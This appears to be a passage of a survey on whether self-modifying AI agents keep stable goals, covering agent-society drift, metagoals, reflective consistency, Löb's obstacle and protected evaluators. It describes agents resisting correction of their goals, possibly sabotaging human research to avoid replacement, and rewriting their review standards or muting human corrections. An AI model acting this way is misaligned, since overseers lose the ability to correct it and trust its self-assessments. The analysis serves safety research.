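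Real changes are also less regular than those in the model. The customer service agent that discovered refunds was stable for sixty rounds and then changed abruptly, which small independent steps would not produce. The values of σ and k are invented here, so the numbers are useful for comparing the two arrangements but not for predicting how fast a particular agent drifts.

### Whether an isolated society must become unsafe

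Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim about outside correction in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They say a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time.

Their safety standard, π*, is a probability distribution over all possible texts, giving each text the weight it should have by human standards. Θₜ is the state of all the agents at round t. In each round the agents generate N texts and train only on those. The society is isolated if, once the present state is known, π* has no further influence on the next one. It follows that

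I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can be more than zero only if π* is uncertain, as if human standards could have turned out differently. The result is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that nobody can add information about a source by processing a message from it without consulting the source again. For example, editing a letter without contacting its author cannot make it reveal more about what the author thought.

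The theorem shows only that information about π* can't increase from one round to the next, although Wang and colleagues describe it as decreasing with each round. The formula uses "less than or equal to", so the loss can be zero. For example, if the agents' state includes a file of safety rules that no update touches, and each round adds a new tool, the society keeps changing without outside input but loses no information about π*. Keeping that information also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because agents could retain a perfect record of human standards and violate all of them.

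To get a decline, Wang and colleagues need a further argument about training on limited samples. Suppose the agents give some kind of safe response with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each round's training set contains 1,000 texts. The chance that this response is missing from the whole set is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The argument depends on an assumption called locality of maintenance. It holds that if neither a response nor anything similar appears in the training set, the response's expected probability falls by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. Rare safe responses would then tend to disappear over repeated training.

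The assumption is plausible, since training on one thing often weakens another, but it covers only the rounds in which the response is missing. In the simplest model of resampling, each text's new probability is its share of the last sample. The safe response then falls to zero in 37% of first rounds and rises to an average of about 1.6 in 1,000 in the rest, so its overall average stays at 1 in 1,000. For that average to fall, there must be some other effect, such as a bias against safe responses in what the agents select or learn.

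Limited samples do reduce variety. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out the same simple model and measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. On average, diversity falls by a fraction 1/N each round, where N is the number of texts per round, so with 1,000 texts it takes about 690 rounds to halve. This process removes rare outputs whether or not they are safe, and in a society that starts out mostly safe, many of the rare outputs will be unsafe.

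Wang and colleagues measure safety by the divergence between π* and the agents' outputs, which also makes a decline easier to obtain. This divergence grows if the agents produce more unsafe text, but also if they produce only a narrow range of safe text, so an agent that answered every request with the same harmless sentence would score badly. Their formal corollary is therefore more modest than the title. They conclude that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation once parts of the safe range have already become rare.

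The experiments don't settle whether an agent's goals stay stable under constraints it produces itself. Wang and colleagues collected examples from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, including an invented lobster religion that other agents joined and elaborated. These examples show that agents can reinforce one another's nonsense, but they were hand-picked and don't compare the same agents before and after. People also set up the agents and can instruct them, so the forum isn't isolated from human influence. In Liu and colleagues' test, agents whose self-descriptions had been rewritten after time on Moltbook fell for fewer deceptive web pages.

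Wang and colleagues also ran two small systems based on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, an agent wrote questions, a second answered them, and training updated both. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then tried to provoke harmful answers by attaching specially optimised text to harmful requests. In the trained system, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harmfulness rose more slowly in the memory system, but its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell faster.

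Both systems got worse, but the study has no comparison run with outside correction, so isolation may not be the reason. A model's refusals can also weaken after it trains on harmless material. The researchers did not check whether rare safe responses had disappeared from the training data, which is the mechanism their theory proposes.

Two of the remedies Wang and colleagues suggest give reason to doubt the word "impossible". One is a filter with hard-coded safety rules, and the other periodically compares the agents with the original model and rolls back any that have strayed too far. Both could run on information fixed before the society started. If the filter or the original model is stored in a part of the society's state that no update can change, the society is still isolated by their definition. (In the drift model, restoring the original goal every 20 edits keeps the variance at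 or below 20.) The paper supports the weaker claim that a society training on its own output may lose whatever its training does nothing to preserve.

Even a valid proof would not apply to every closed set of constraints, because a closed set need not be isolated. The coding assistant, for example, can revise its own rules and still take corrections from its user every day.

### A criterion from outside

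Zenil and colleagues are interested in whether AI systems can improve themselves without limit, and they start from what happens when a model learns only to imitate its own output. Let Q be the present model's distribution of outputs and R its successor's. The successor's average error on Q's output is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the output, which training can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If pure self-imitation works perfectly, the model's goals don't improve or deteriorate. Any change in them comes from imperfect copying or from another criterion in the loop.

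They conclude that self-improvement needs a criterion that does more than reproduce the model's current output. This criterion doesn't have to come from people. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can reject a model's proof regardless of the model's confidence. The danger arises when one family of models supplies the proposals, the standard and the judgement, since a rising score may then reflect only the models' growing agreement with each other.

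Their model of correction resembles the drift model without the random steps. Each new distribution is a mixture of a fixed reference P and the present model:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

The share of the original error that remains after several rounds is the product of the values of (1 − α) from each round. Zenil and colleagues reject the requirement that α stay above some minimum, because they consider it too strong. If α shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its original size after 99 rounds and continues towards zero. If α shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total correction is too small, and the error never falls below half its original size.

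Fading correction is riskier than this suggests, because an agent that keeps editing itself keeps introducing new errors. With the first schedule and σ = 1, the drift model gives a variance of about 34 after 100 edits, and the variance keeps rising. For the same reason, Zenil and colleagues add a second condition, that the samples grow fast enough for the noise to become negligible compared with the correction.

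A criterion that measures improvement does not necessarily keep an agent's goals stable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's programming benchmarks, for example, would not have corrected its agents if they had become less cautious. In the drift model, k can be large for one goal and zero for another. Zenil and colleagues identify a harder problem for open-ended systems, which may need to improve the evaluator as well. The more of its evaluation a system rewrites, the harder it is to tell whether a better result reflects progress or only agreement with the system's own standards.

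### Metagoals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) seeks stability within the agent by giving it a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. He rejects locked components and guardrails for systems at or above human level, arguing that such systems would work around them or persuade somebody to change them.

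In the simplest version, the agent has goals G(t) at time t and a measure d of the distance between two sets of goals. It should modify itself so that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

where N is a fixed interval and c is less than 1. Each change in goals must be smaller than the last by at least that factor. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, all the changes together come to less than

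1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

The goals therefore settle, but they may end up ten times as far from the original goals as the first change moved them, because the condition compares each version only with the one before it.

Goertzel supports the proposal with the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a process brings any two starting points closer together by a fixed factor, repeating it leads from every starting point to the same final one. The metagoal doesn't guarantee this. For example, one agent's goal could start at 0 and move by 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on, approaching 2. A second agent's goal could start at 10 and make the same moves, approaching 12. Both satisfy the condition at every step with c = 0.6, but they stay 10 apart. A pull towards a shared reference, as in the drift model, would bring them together.

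Goertzel accepts that random disturbances would keep the changes from dying out, and expects a small, lasting tremor like that of a damped oscillator. But the metagoal supplies only damping, with no equivalent of the spring that returns an oscillator to one place, so the goal can drift. Suppose each change is half the previous one plus a random step with a variance of 1. The changes stay small, but after 100 intervals the variance of the goal itself is about 393, nearly four times that of the plain random walk, because each random step is followed by smaller ones in the same direction.

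One further version lets the agent revise the metagoal, and another lets it revise the distance measure as well, provided that those changes also shrink. An agent could make a large change look small by changing how it measures, so Goertzel requires the agent to evaluate the new measure using the old one. For the analysis, he also assumes a fixed measure over everything, which the agent never uses.

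For agents whose goals ought to develop, he proposes moderated goal evolution. One form limits how far the goals may move in each interval. It adds four requirements:

- The agent's possible states stay within a bounded range that a finite number of examples can approximate (compactness).
- A weighted average of two workable states is also workable (convexity).
- Small changes in the past lead to small changes later (continuity).
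- The agent searches systematically through possible self-modifications, for instance by simulating them.

The states are probability distributions over what the agent does during an interval, so a single sudden decision need not violate continuity. Under these conditions, a theorem by the mathematician Juliusz Schauder implies that the agent's changes would leave at least one distribution unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach it. For example, the centre of a turning disc stays fixed, but every other point keeps circling. Goertzel relies on the hypothesis that the search will bring the agent close to such a distribution.

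A limit on change per interval also allows large changes to accumulate over time. If the assistant may alter a tenth of its rule each week, a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve them all and end up with a rule that shares nothing with the original. Even at Goertzel's fixed point, only the statistical pattern of change stays the same, and the goals may keep changing.

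Goertzel calls the treatment semi-formal and lists seven ways the contraction argument could fail. Noise or a rare extreme event could outweigh the metagoal. The distance measure could miss what matters, for example by comparing the wording of a prompt while the agent's conduct changes. The agent might give the metagoal too little effort, or gradually modify itself in ways that escape it. An agent that can rewrite its goals can usually rewrite its metagoal too, so the proposal works only as long as the agent chooses to keep the metagoal.

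## Reflective consistency: whether the agent endorses the rules it writes

Whether an agent keeps its metagoal depends on the standard it uses to judge the alternatives. An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by its current aims and beliefs, it would choose to keep its aims and decision rules. There is an old argument that rational agents will meet this condition, at least for their aims.

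### Why a rational agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves and preserve their goals unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. An agent has reason to preserve a goal because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it.

Suppose the coding assistant aims to catch faults and is considering a new aim, frequent releases. It predicts these monthly results:

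| Choice | Faults caught | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present aim | 10 | 20 |
| Adopt the new aim | 4 | 30 |

Judging by its present aim, the assistant scores keeping that aim at 10 and switching to the new one at 4. If it judged by the new aim, it would score switching at 30 and keeping the present aim at 20. It has only its present aim to decide with, so it declines to switch, even though it would have approved of the switch afterwards.

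The argument has exceptions, because a rational agent of this kind protects its goal only as a means of achieving it. If another team offered to find eight extra faults a month on condition that the assistant switch, switching would yield 12 faults, so the assistant should accept, given its present aim.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three ways of valuing the future. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and chooses the policy (its rule for picking actions) or the utility function (its scoring of outcomes) that it will use next. They assume that the world never reacts to the self-modification itself, which excludes offers like the other team's.

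In all three cases, the value of a choice is the expected score of the next moment plus the value of everything after it, which a discount factor γ below 1 makes count for less:

- **Hedonistic:** E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]. The agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- **Ignorant:** E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)]. It scores the future with its present function uₜ, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy π would stay in force.
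- **Realistic:** E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]. It scores the future with its present function and predicts the actions of the policy it would really have after the change.

The coding assistant's choice comes out differently under each:

| Way of valuing | Value of keeping the aim | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 30 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 4 | Keep |

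A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 forever. It then has no reason to play well. An ignorant agent has no motive to change itself or to avoid changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy of a realistic agent does as well as the first, judged by the original utility function. Suppose the agent switched to a policy that would do worse after an observation that might occur. Keeping the original policy would then have scored higher, which contradicts the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. The same reasoning applies at each later step. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for agents that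 modify themselves only when the change is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues' proof also covers agents that break ties at random.

The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code. It protects the original utility function even if the designers got it wrong, and a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board software so that it reports wins, because that changes what the program observes without changing its utility function.

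The way a scaffold handles a revision can resemble the use of one of these values, although language-model agents don't compute them. In Stroganov's experiment, the model decided whether to commit a new prompt while still running on the old one, which is close to the realistic arrangement. It would have been closer to the hedonistic one if the copy running on the draft had decided. An assistant that edits an instruction file without considering how the edit will change its later work is closest to the ignorant agent.

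### Trusting a successor's proofs

The realistic agent needs to predict what its successor will do. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is named, sets a very high standard for this prediction by requiring proof. According to *Gödel Machines*, its initial code includes axioms describing its hardware, software and utility function, along with a program that searches for proofs that a rewrite is useful. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to look for another, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal. According to his history of AI, *2006* (2007), the rewrites may even remove the proof searcher.

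When a rewrite leaves later decisions to a successor that will rely on its own proofs, the present agent has to establish that whatever the successor proves will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far the agent can do this.

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

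The statement □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". T can prove this statement only if T can also prove P itself.

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add the assumption "P is false" to T. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P, and therefore that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. It can thus prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since "P is false" contradicts T, T proves P.

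For an agent that acts only on proof, the consequences follow in five steps:

1. The agent approves a successor only if T proves that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. The successor will face situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check each action in advance. It knows only that the successor will take an action b if T proves "b is safe".
3. The agent therefore has to prove, for every b, that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
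4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it already proves to be safe. To prove it for every action, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including deleting the customer database.
5. If T proves only true statements, it can't do that. The agent then can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

The successor in this argument may be perfectly reliable. The agent fails to be reflectively consistent because it can't justify its own way of deciding, even though its aims never change.

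An agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker system, which the agent's own system can prove sound. But the successor then needs a still weaker system for its own successor. An agent that starts with ten extra assumptions of this kind can pass control to ten successors in turn before the assumptions run out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines a tiling agent as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

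Later work has moved towards that question. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description by the researcher Abram Demski, treats tiling as a general problem of when one intelligence can trust another. In the discussion of the proposal, someone who appears to be Demski writes that they have lost interest in the Löbian approach, because results about probabilities seem strong enough and need less suspicious solutions. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a current version of the problem, which is when one of two idealised reasoners should trust the other. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress.

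Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem of this newer kind in 2025, but it assumes that the agent knows exactly which choices its future self will find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes this assumption. If the agent's estimate of the value of those choices is off by at most ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than making no change. Full tiling requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all available self-modifications together.

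Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid the Löbian obstacle by not requiring proof. Zhang and colleagues add a reason not to require it by proving that no general procedure can decide whether a given change to a program is an improvement. Löb's theorem limits what an agent can know for certain about its successor, but the agent can still trust the successor on good evidence if it accepts some errors.

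### When small errors are enough

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to Everitt and colleagues' theorem when the agent is slightly imperfect. One of their agents has accurate knowledge but makes choices that may fall short of the best by up to ε. They prove that at step t, the expected loss from its self-modifications can reach about

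min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most utility the agent could obtain from then on. The first term grows exponentially with t because the agent discounts the future. Discounted to the start, a loss of δ at step t is only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε will tolerate any later loss whose discounted value is at most ε.

With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10. If ε is 0.1 (1% of that maximum), the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and ε still at 1% of the maximum, the possible loss reaches the maximum at about step 460.

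Other imperfections don't grow in this way. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs or discount the future too steeply, but if it always makes the choice it judges best, the bound on its loss stays the same over time. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at every moment and γ is 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2. Such an agent does not modify itself in ways it judges to be worse, and its judgement is nearly right. An agent that chooses imperfectly may install a successor with much worse judgement, because nothing in the model requires the successor to be nearly optimal.

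These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. They don't show that a typical agent would make the most damaging change its tolerance allows. But their result does mean that the guarantee for perfectly rational agents need not hold for almost rational ones, and every real agent is at best almost rational.

### Edits that outgrow the evidence

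An agent can also approve each edit for a good reason and end up less able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension. The agent in the paper accepts an edit if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility on the evidence it has. The risky edits are the ones that enlarge the set of rules the agent can represent, not the ones that change how it searches for a good rule.

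Their example is an agent that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With 20 training examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit tells the agent nothing about new cases. If its utility rewards each increase in degree, the agent counts every increase as progress, even as a good fit becomes weaker evidence that it will classify new numbers correctly. A coding agent that keeps editing until the visible tests pass can have the same problem.

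The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent remains guaranteed to learn from enough data, whatever the data's source, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its own edits has a finite VC dimension.

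They propose two gates for edits. One limits how flexible the rules can be, based on the amount of data. The other requires the new version to beat the old one on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is how far a validation score may be from the truth and τ is the minimum real gain. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, an edit must win by 8 points. Even if the new version's score is 3 points too high and the old version's is 3 points too low, the real gain is still 2 points. An agent with a 30% error rate can therefore make at most ten such edits if the best possible rate is 10%.

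An agent that loses a guarantee covering every possible source of data may still learn from the source it has, since large neural networks can fit random labels and still do well on new cases from real tasks. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent that acts in the world affects what it sees next. Still, the example shows how an agent's approval of its edits can lose its value as evidence, because an agent that judges each edit by how well it fits the data will approve of the polynomial of degree 19 and of whatever that polynomial predicts.

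### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

Omohundro expected advanced systems both to improve themselves and to protect their goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that these tendencies conflict and that the second will usually win. An AI that creates a more capable successor faces the same problem as people who create a more capable AI, because the successor may pursue something else. (Salib writes of AIs that "fear" this, but means only that they would act as if they did.)

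Copying an AI's objective into its successor does not ensure that the successor will serve the AI's goals. If the objective gives an AI credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective is a competitor. Even a shared objective may fail, since training can instil a goal that only resembles the objective. Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips but came to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor learns to value casting metal, which is more efficient. The successor makes more paper clips but bends little metal. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal in its own weights, which nobody knows how to do.

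Whether an AI holds back from improving itself therefore depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders and expects this one, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would then stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, the AI would not need to stop, but people could probably solve alignment too. Salib also expects AIs to avoid an arms race more easily than people do, for instance by showing one another their code.

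In Everitt and colleagues' terms, Salib's AI is a realistic agent that is unsure what its successor will value. Salib's argument does not apply to every AI that could improve itself, because a hedonistic agent would not mind a change of goal and an ignorant one would not foresee its effects.

Even a realistic agent may decide to take the risk. Suppose a successor that shares the agent's aim would achieve g times as much of it as the agent can, and a successor with another aim would achieve none. If p is the chance that the aim carries over, improving is worth it when

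pg > 1

The chance p has to exceed one in three if g is 3, and 83% if g is 1.2. Declining to improve itself may also be worth less to the agent than this assumes, because, as Salib points out, people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If the agent expects to be replaced with probability q, and thinks a replacement that people build would achieve none of its aim, it should improve itself when pg > 1 − q. With q at 80% and g at 1.2, p only has to exceed 17%. Salib instead concludes from the threat of replacement that AIs might sabotage people's research.

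The argument is also weaker for text edits than for training. An assistant that adds a line to its instructions keeps the same weights, can read what it added and can often remove it. Salib recognises that the difficulties are clearest for new training, and also considers other routes, such as making exact copies or building faster hardware.

Developments since 2024 don't look much like a pause. Models lead a growing share of the work on their successors, as Anthropic's estimates for Claude indicate, and agents such as Ouroboros rewrite their own code. Salib could answer that people direct the work at Anthropic, and that today's models may lack goals that a successor could threaten. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the prediction harder to test, because a model that helps build its successor counts as evidence against it only if the model has such goals and is free to refuse.

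### Rules an agent produces and rules it endorses

Closure concerns where a rule comes from. Reflective consistency concerns whether the agent would keep the rule if it had the choice. Either can occur without the other:

| | The agent would keep the rule | The agent would drop the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule belongs to a closed set** | The assistant's notes and its rule about payment tests produce each other, and the rule serves its aim of catching faults | A rule to try quick workarounds fills the notes with workarounds, which lead the assistant to renew the rule, although it aims to fix causes |
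| **The rule does not belong to a closed set** | The designers wrote the chess program's utility function, and a realistic version of the program refuses to change it | A company's fixed prompt tells a chatbot to praise a product, and the chatbot would delete the line if it could |

An investigator can test for closure by removing a rule and seeing whether it returns, and for endorsement by showing the agent what happens with and without the rule and letting it choose. The workaround rule could return after every deletion even if the assistant would reject it in every such comparison, because the assistant renews it in small steps without weighing it against its aim. People can be in the same position, since few patients with panic disorder would choose to keep the loop that sustains it.

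The second test is hard to run on a language model because the rule may influence the verdict. A model whose prompt includes "you are decisive" may prefer the decisive answer for that reason alone. The investigator should therefore ask for the verdict with and without the rule in the input. If the two verdicts differ, the model's endorsement is partly an effect of the rule.

What the agent writes about its edits is weaker evidence still, as GPT-4o's unsupported claims of progress in Stroganov's experiment show.

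### When endorsement is cheap

An agent's endorsement of its rules means little if it would have endorsed any rules. This can happen when the same loop edits both the rules and the standard for judging them. Everitt and colleagues note that every policy is the best possible one under some utility function, such as one that gives maximum utility whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. An agent that can choose its standard after choosing its rules can therefore endorse any rules.

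Suppose the coding assistant keeps a review guide, a file that tells it to judge changes to its rules by the number of faults caught. It considers a new rule that favours quick releases, with the same predicted results as before. Under the current guide, the new rule loses, with 4 faults caught against 10. But the assistant might put the new rule and a new guide that counts releases into a single edit, and judge that edit by the new guide. The edit then wins, with 30 releases against 20.

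Making the assistant change the guide first, and judge that change by the old guide, helps only if the assistant looks far enough ahead. Changing the guide does not by itself reduce the number of faults caught, because the guide affects only later decisions. An assistant that checks only the immediate effect will accept the new guide, and the new rule will then pass easily. A realistic agent would foresee that the new guide leads to the new rule and to four faults a month, and would reject the guide at the start.

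The guarantee provided by the two gates that Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose holds only if the part of the agent that applies them stays fixed, or if every change to that part preserves the same limit on flexibility. Otherwise the agent has a reason to loosen the gates, since they stop it from making edits that would raise its utility. Protecting the gates then requires another safeguard, which itself needs protecting, and Wang and colleagues say they haven't fully solved this regress. Some systems change their evaluators on purpose. Zhang and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators along with its agents, but in limited periods meant to keep the scores steady enough to guide the search.

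An agent can also keep endorsing its rules because it has lost the ability to learn what is wrong with them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that takes in both task rewards and human corrections. Its self-edits gradually reduce the weight of the corrections to almost nothing. The learner continues to improve at its tasks and still processes each correction, but the corrections hardly change it. Such an agent would pass a test of reflective consistency, because evidence against its rules no longer affects its judgement. The paper offers this as a hypothesis with a small synthetic study behind it, and doesn't claim to have shown it in a deployed system.

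An agent's endorsement of a rule is therefore weaker evidence the more of its own judging process it can rewrite. In design (c), where memory and prompt produce each other, the agent judges rules mostly through its weights, which it can't edit. Its approval is still some evidence that a rule meets the standards it learned in training. In design (e), the agent also writes training data, so a rule can shape the weights later used to judge it. To check for this, an investigator can keep an early copy of the weights and the review guide, and have that copy compare the results of the old and new rules without knowing which is which. If the current agent prefers the new rule and the early copy rejects it, the standard has changed along with the rule.

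## Keeping the designers' specification in force

An agent can endorse every rule it follows and still have moved away from what its designers laid down. The two conditions on a constraint give the designers a way to check. Their specification is in force if:

1. It still makes the difference to the agent's behaviour that they meant it to make.
2. The agent's own activity does not alter it.

The first condition is stricter here than for constraints in general, which only have to affect the agent in some way. An agent instructed to ask before deleting data might instead announce each deletion without waiting for an answer. The instruction would still affect the agent, but not as intended. The second condition applies only to the agent, so designers can still revise the specification, and the revised version must then be in force.

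### Four ways to lapse

A self-modifying agent can overwrite its designers' specification. The specification can also lose force while its text stays intact, either because newer constraints outweigh it or because a retrained model interprets it differently. In a third case, the specification still governs the agent and its wording is unchanged for now, but the agent has taken over maintaining it. The wording is still the designers' own only because the agent keeps reproducing it, so the specification is no longer an external constraint.

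The table shows how each could happen to the instruction "ask before changing the customer database" in the coding assistant.

| How it lapses | Example | Does the stored text match the original? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrites it | The assistant shortens a long instruction file and drops the line | No |
| Newer constraints outweigh it | Dozens of notes record that the user approved such changes at once and disliked the delay, and the assistant stops asking | Yes |
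| Changed weights lead to a different reading | After training on examples it wrote, the model posts a notice, treats that as asking, and goes ahead | Yes |
| Its upkeep passes to the agent | The assistant rewrites the whole file every month and has copied the line each time so far | Yes, until a copy differs |

Comparing files reveals only the first case. Removing the notes or restoring the earlier weights can distinguish the next two. If the assistant starts asking again once the notes are removed, the notes were outweighing the instruction. If it starts asking again only when the same files run with the earlier weights, its reading of the instruction has changed. Detecting the last case requires finding out who wrote the current copy.

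### Constraints outside the agent's reach

The simplest way to protect the specification from being overwritten is to keep part of it where the agent can't write. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a program able to rewrite all of itself can replace even its own controlling code. Anything that must stay fixed therefore has to be outside the part the program can rewrite.

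*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own scaffold but has no access to the scoring code, the held-back test data or the passwords. A separate program does the scoring and rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. If an edit produces an unusually large gain, the program holds it for review. The agent may propose new evaluators, but they do nothing until a person approves them. In autonomous mode, three checks replace the person: a trial on known cases, an audit that looks for exploits, and a blind re-check of the final result.

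These measures keep the agent from altering its tests, but the tests can still be flawed. Two of the checking programs the operator wrote had exploitable faults for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) argues that an agent that may be compromised or drifting can't be the sole authority over its own limits. His design has two checks that learning can't change. One controls what information the agent may receive, and the other which of its actions take effect.

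A check on actions can protect against more than overwriting. If the database rejects any change the user hasn't confirmed, the user is still protected when the assistant's notes outweigh the instruction to ask first or a retrained model misreads it. But designers can enforce in code only what they can describe in advance as a property of an action. They can write a permission setting for "ask before changing the database" but not for "be honest with the user".

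Much of a specification therefore has to remain as text or in the weights. Ouroboros, the coding agent that edits its own source code, uses both text and code. Razzhigaev and colleagues give it a constitution that the scaffold always loads, with five core principles that the agent may not delete or demote. One of them preserves the operator's authority to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. Under another rule, no code, prompt or argument from the constitution may delay an emergency stop, which the supervisor program enforces. Most of the other principles depend more on the model following them, so newer text could still outweigh them.

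*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an agent never gain authority by creating a capability. If the assistant writes a tool for tidying the customer database, the tool should start with no right to change the database, and any right it later receives should expire. Dalek separated capability from authority less strictly, since its constructor gave a model-written controller permissions that the model's own program lacked. Withdrawing a permission when something it relied on has changed remains an open problem.

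### Explicit approval for changes to limits

Some limits will need to change as an agent's work changes. Dias Ferreira separates what an agent may learn for itself from what somebody has to approve. In his theory, an agent's constraint structure, φ, has three parts:

- which sources of information the agent may use
- which actions it may choose in the present situation
- what learning may change, and what requires approval

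Write S for the agent's state and θ for its learned parameters. Every update must then satisfy

(Sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ∈ Uₜ

where Uₜ is the set of updates that the present limits allow. Learning selects an update from this set but can't enlarge the set. Only explicit approval can change the limits, and the agent has to authenticate whoever gives an instruction. A web page that orders the agent to do something counts as evidence about the situation, not as a command. Authority can't grow through delegation either: an agent that hands work to a second agent can't permit it anything beyond what the first was entitled to pass on.

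This rule would prevent both overwriting and the transfer of upkeep, but the theory comes without experiments. The set Uₜ is also much easier to enforce for files than for weights, because a scaffold can block writes to a named file, while nobody can yet tell by inspecting a proposed weight change whether it will alter how the model interprets a limit.

Dias Ferreira also defines a measure of gradual departure, called agency loss:

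L = V(b′) − V(b)

The loss is V(b′) − V(b), where V is the value of an action by the designers' standard, b′ is the best action they permit, and b is the action the agent chose. If the designers permit both a full and a partial test run, and value them at 10 and 7, an assistant that chooses the partial run has a loss of 3, even if its own revised rules favour that choice. Actions the designers don't permit are counted separately, as violations. The measure is useful when newer constraints are slowly outweighing the specification, because the loss can rise before the agent breaks any rule. However, it requires someone to state the values, which designers rarely do.

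Because small changes add up, the approver also needs to compare each proposal with the original text, not only with the previous version.

### Keeping a rule only when evidence supports it

Reading a proposed rule often doesn't reveal what it will do. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a system that tests the rules an agent writes for itself. The agent proposes rules, and a program it can't edit decides which ones last:

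1. **Detect.** An evaluator scores the agent's work after each turn on a scale from 0 to 1. A long stall or a drop of more than 0.15 from the best score so far triggers a closer check.
2. **Notice.** The program posts what it found in an external workspace. If the closer check confirms a failure, it also saves the session for replay.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice and writes a rule meant to prevent the failure.
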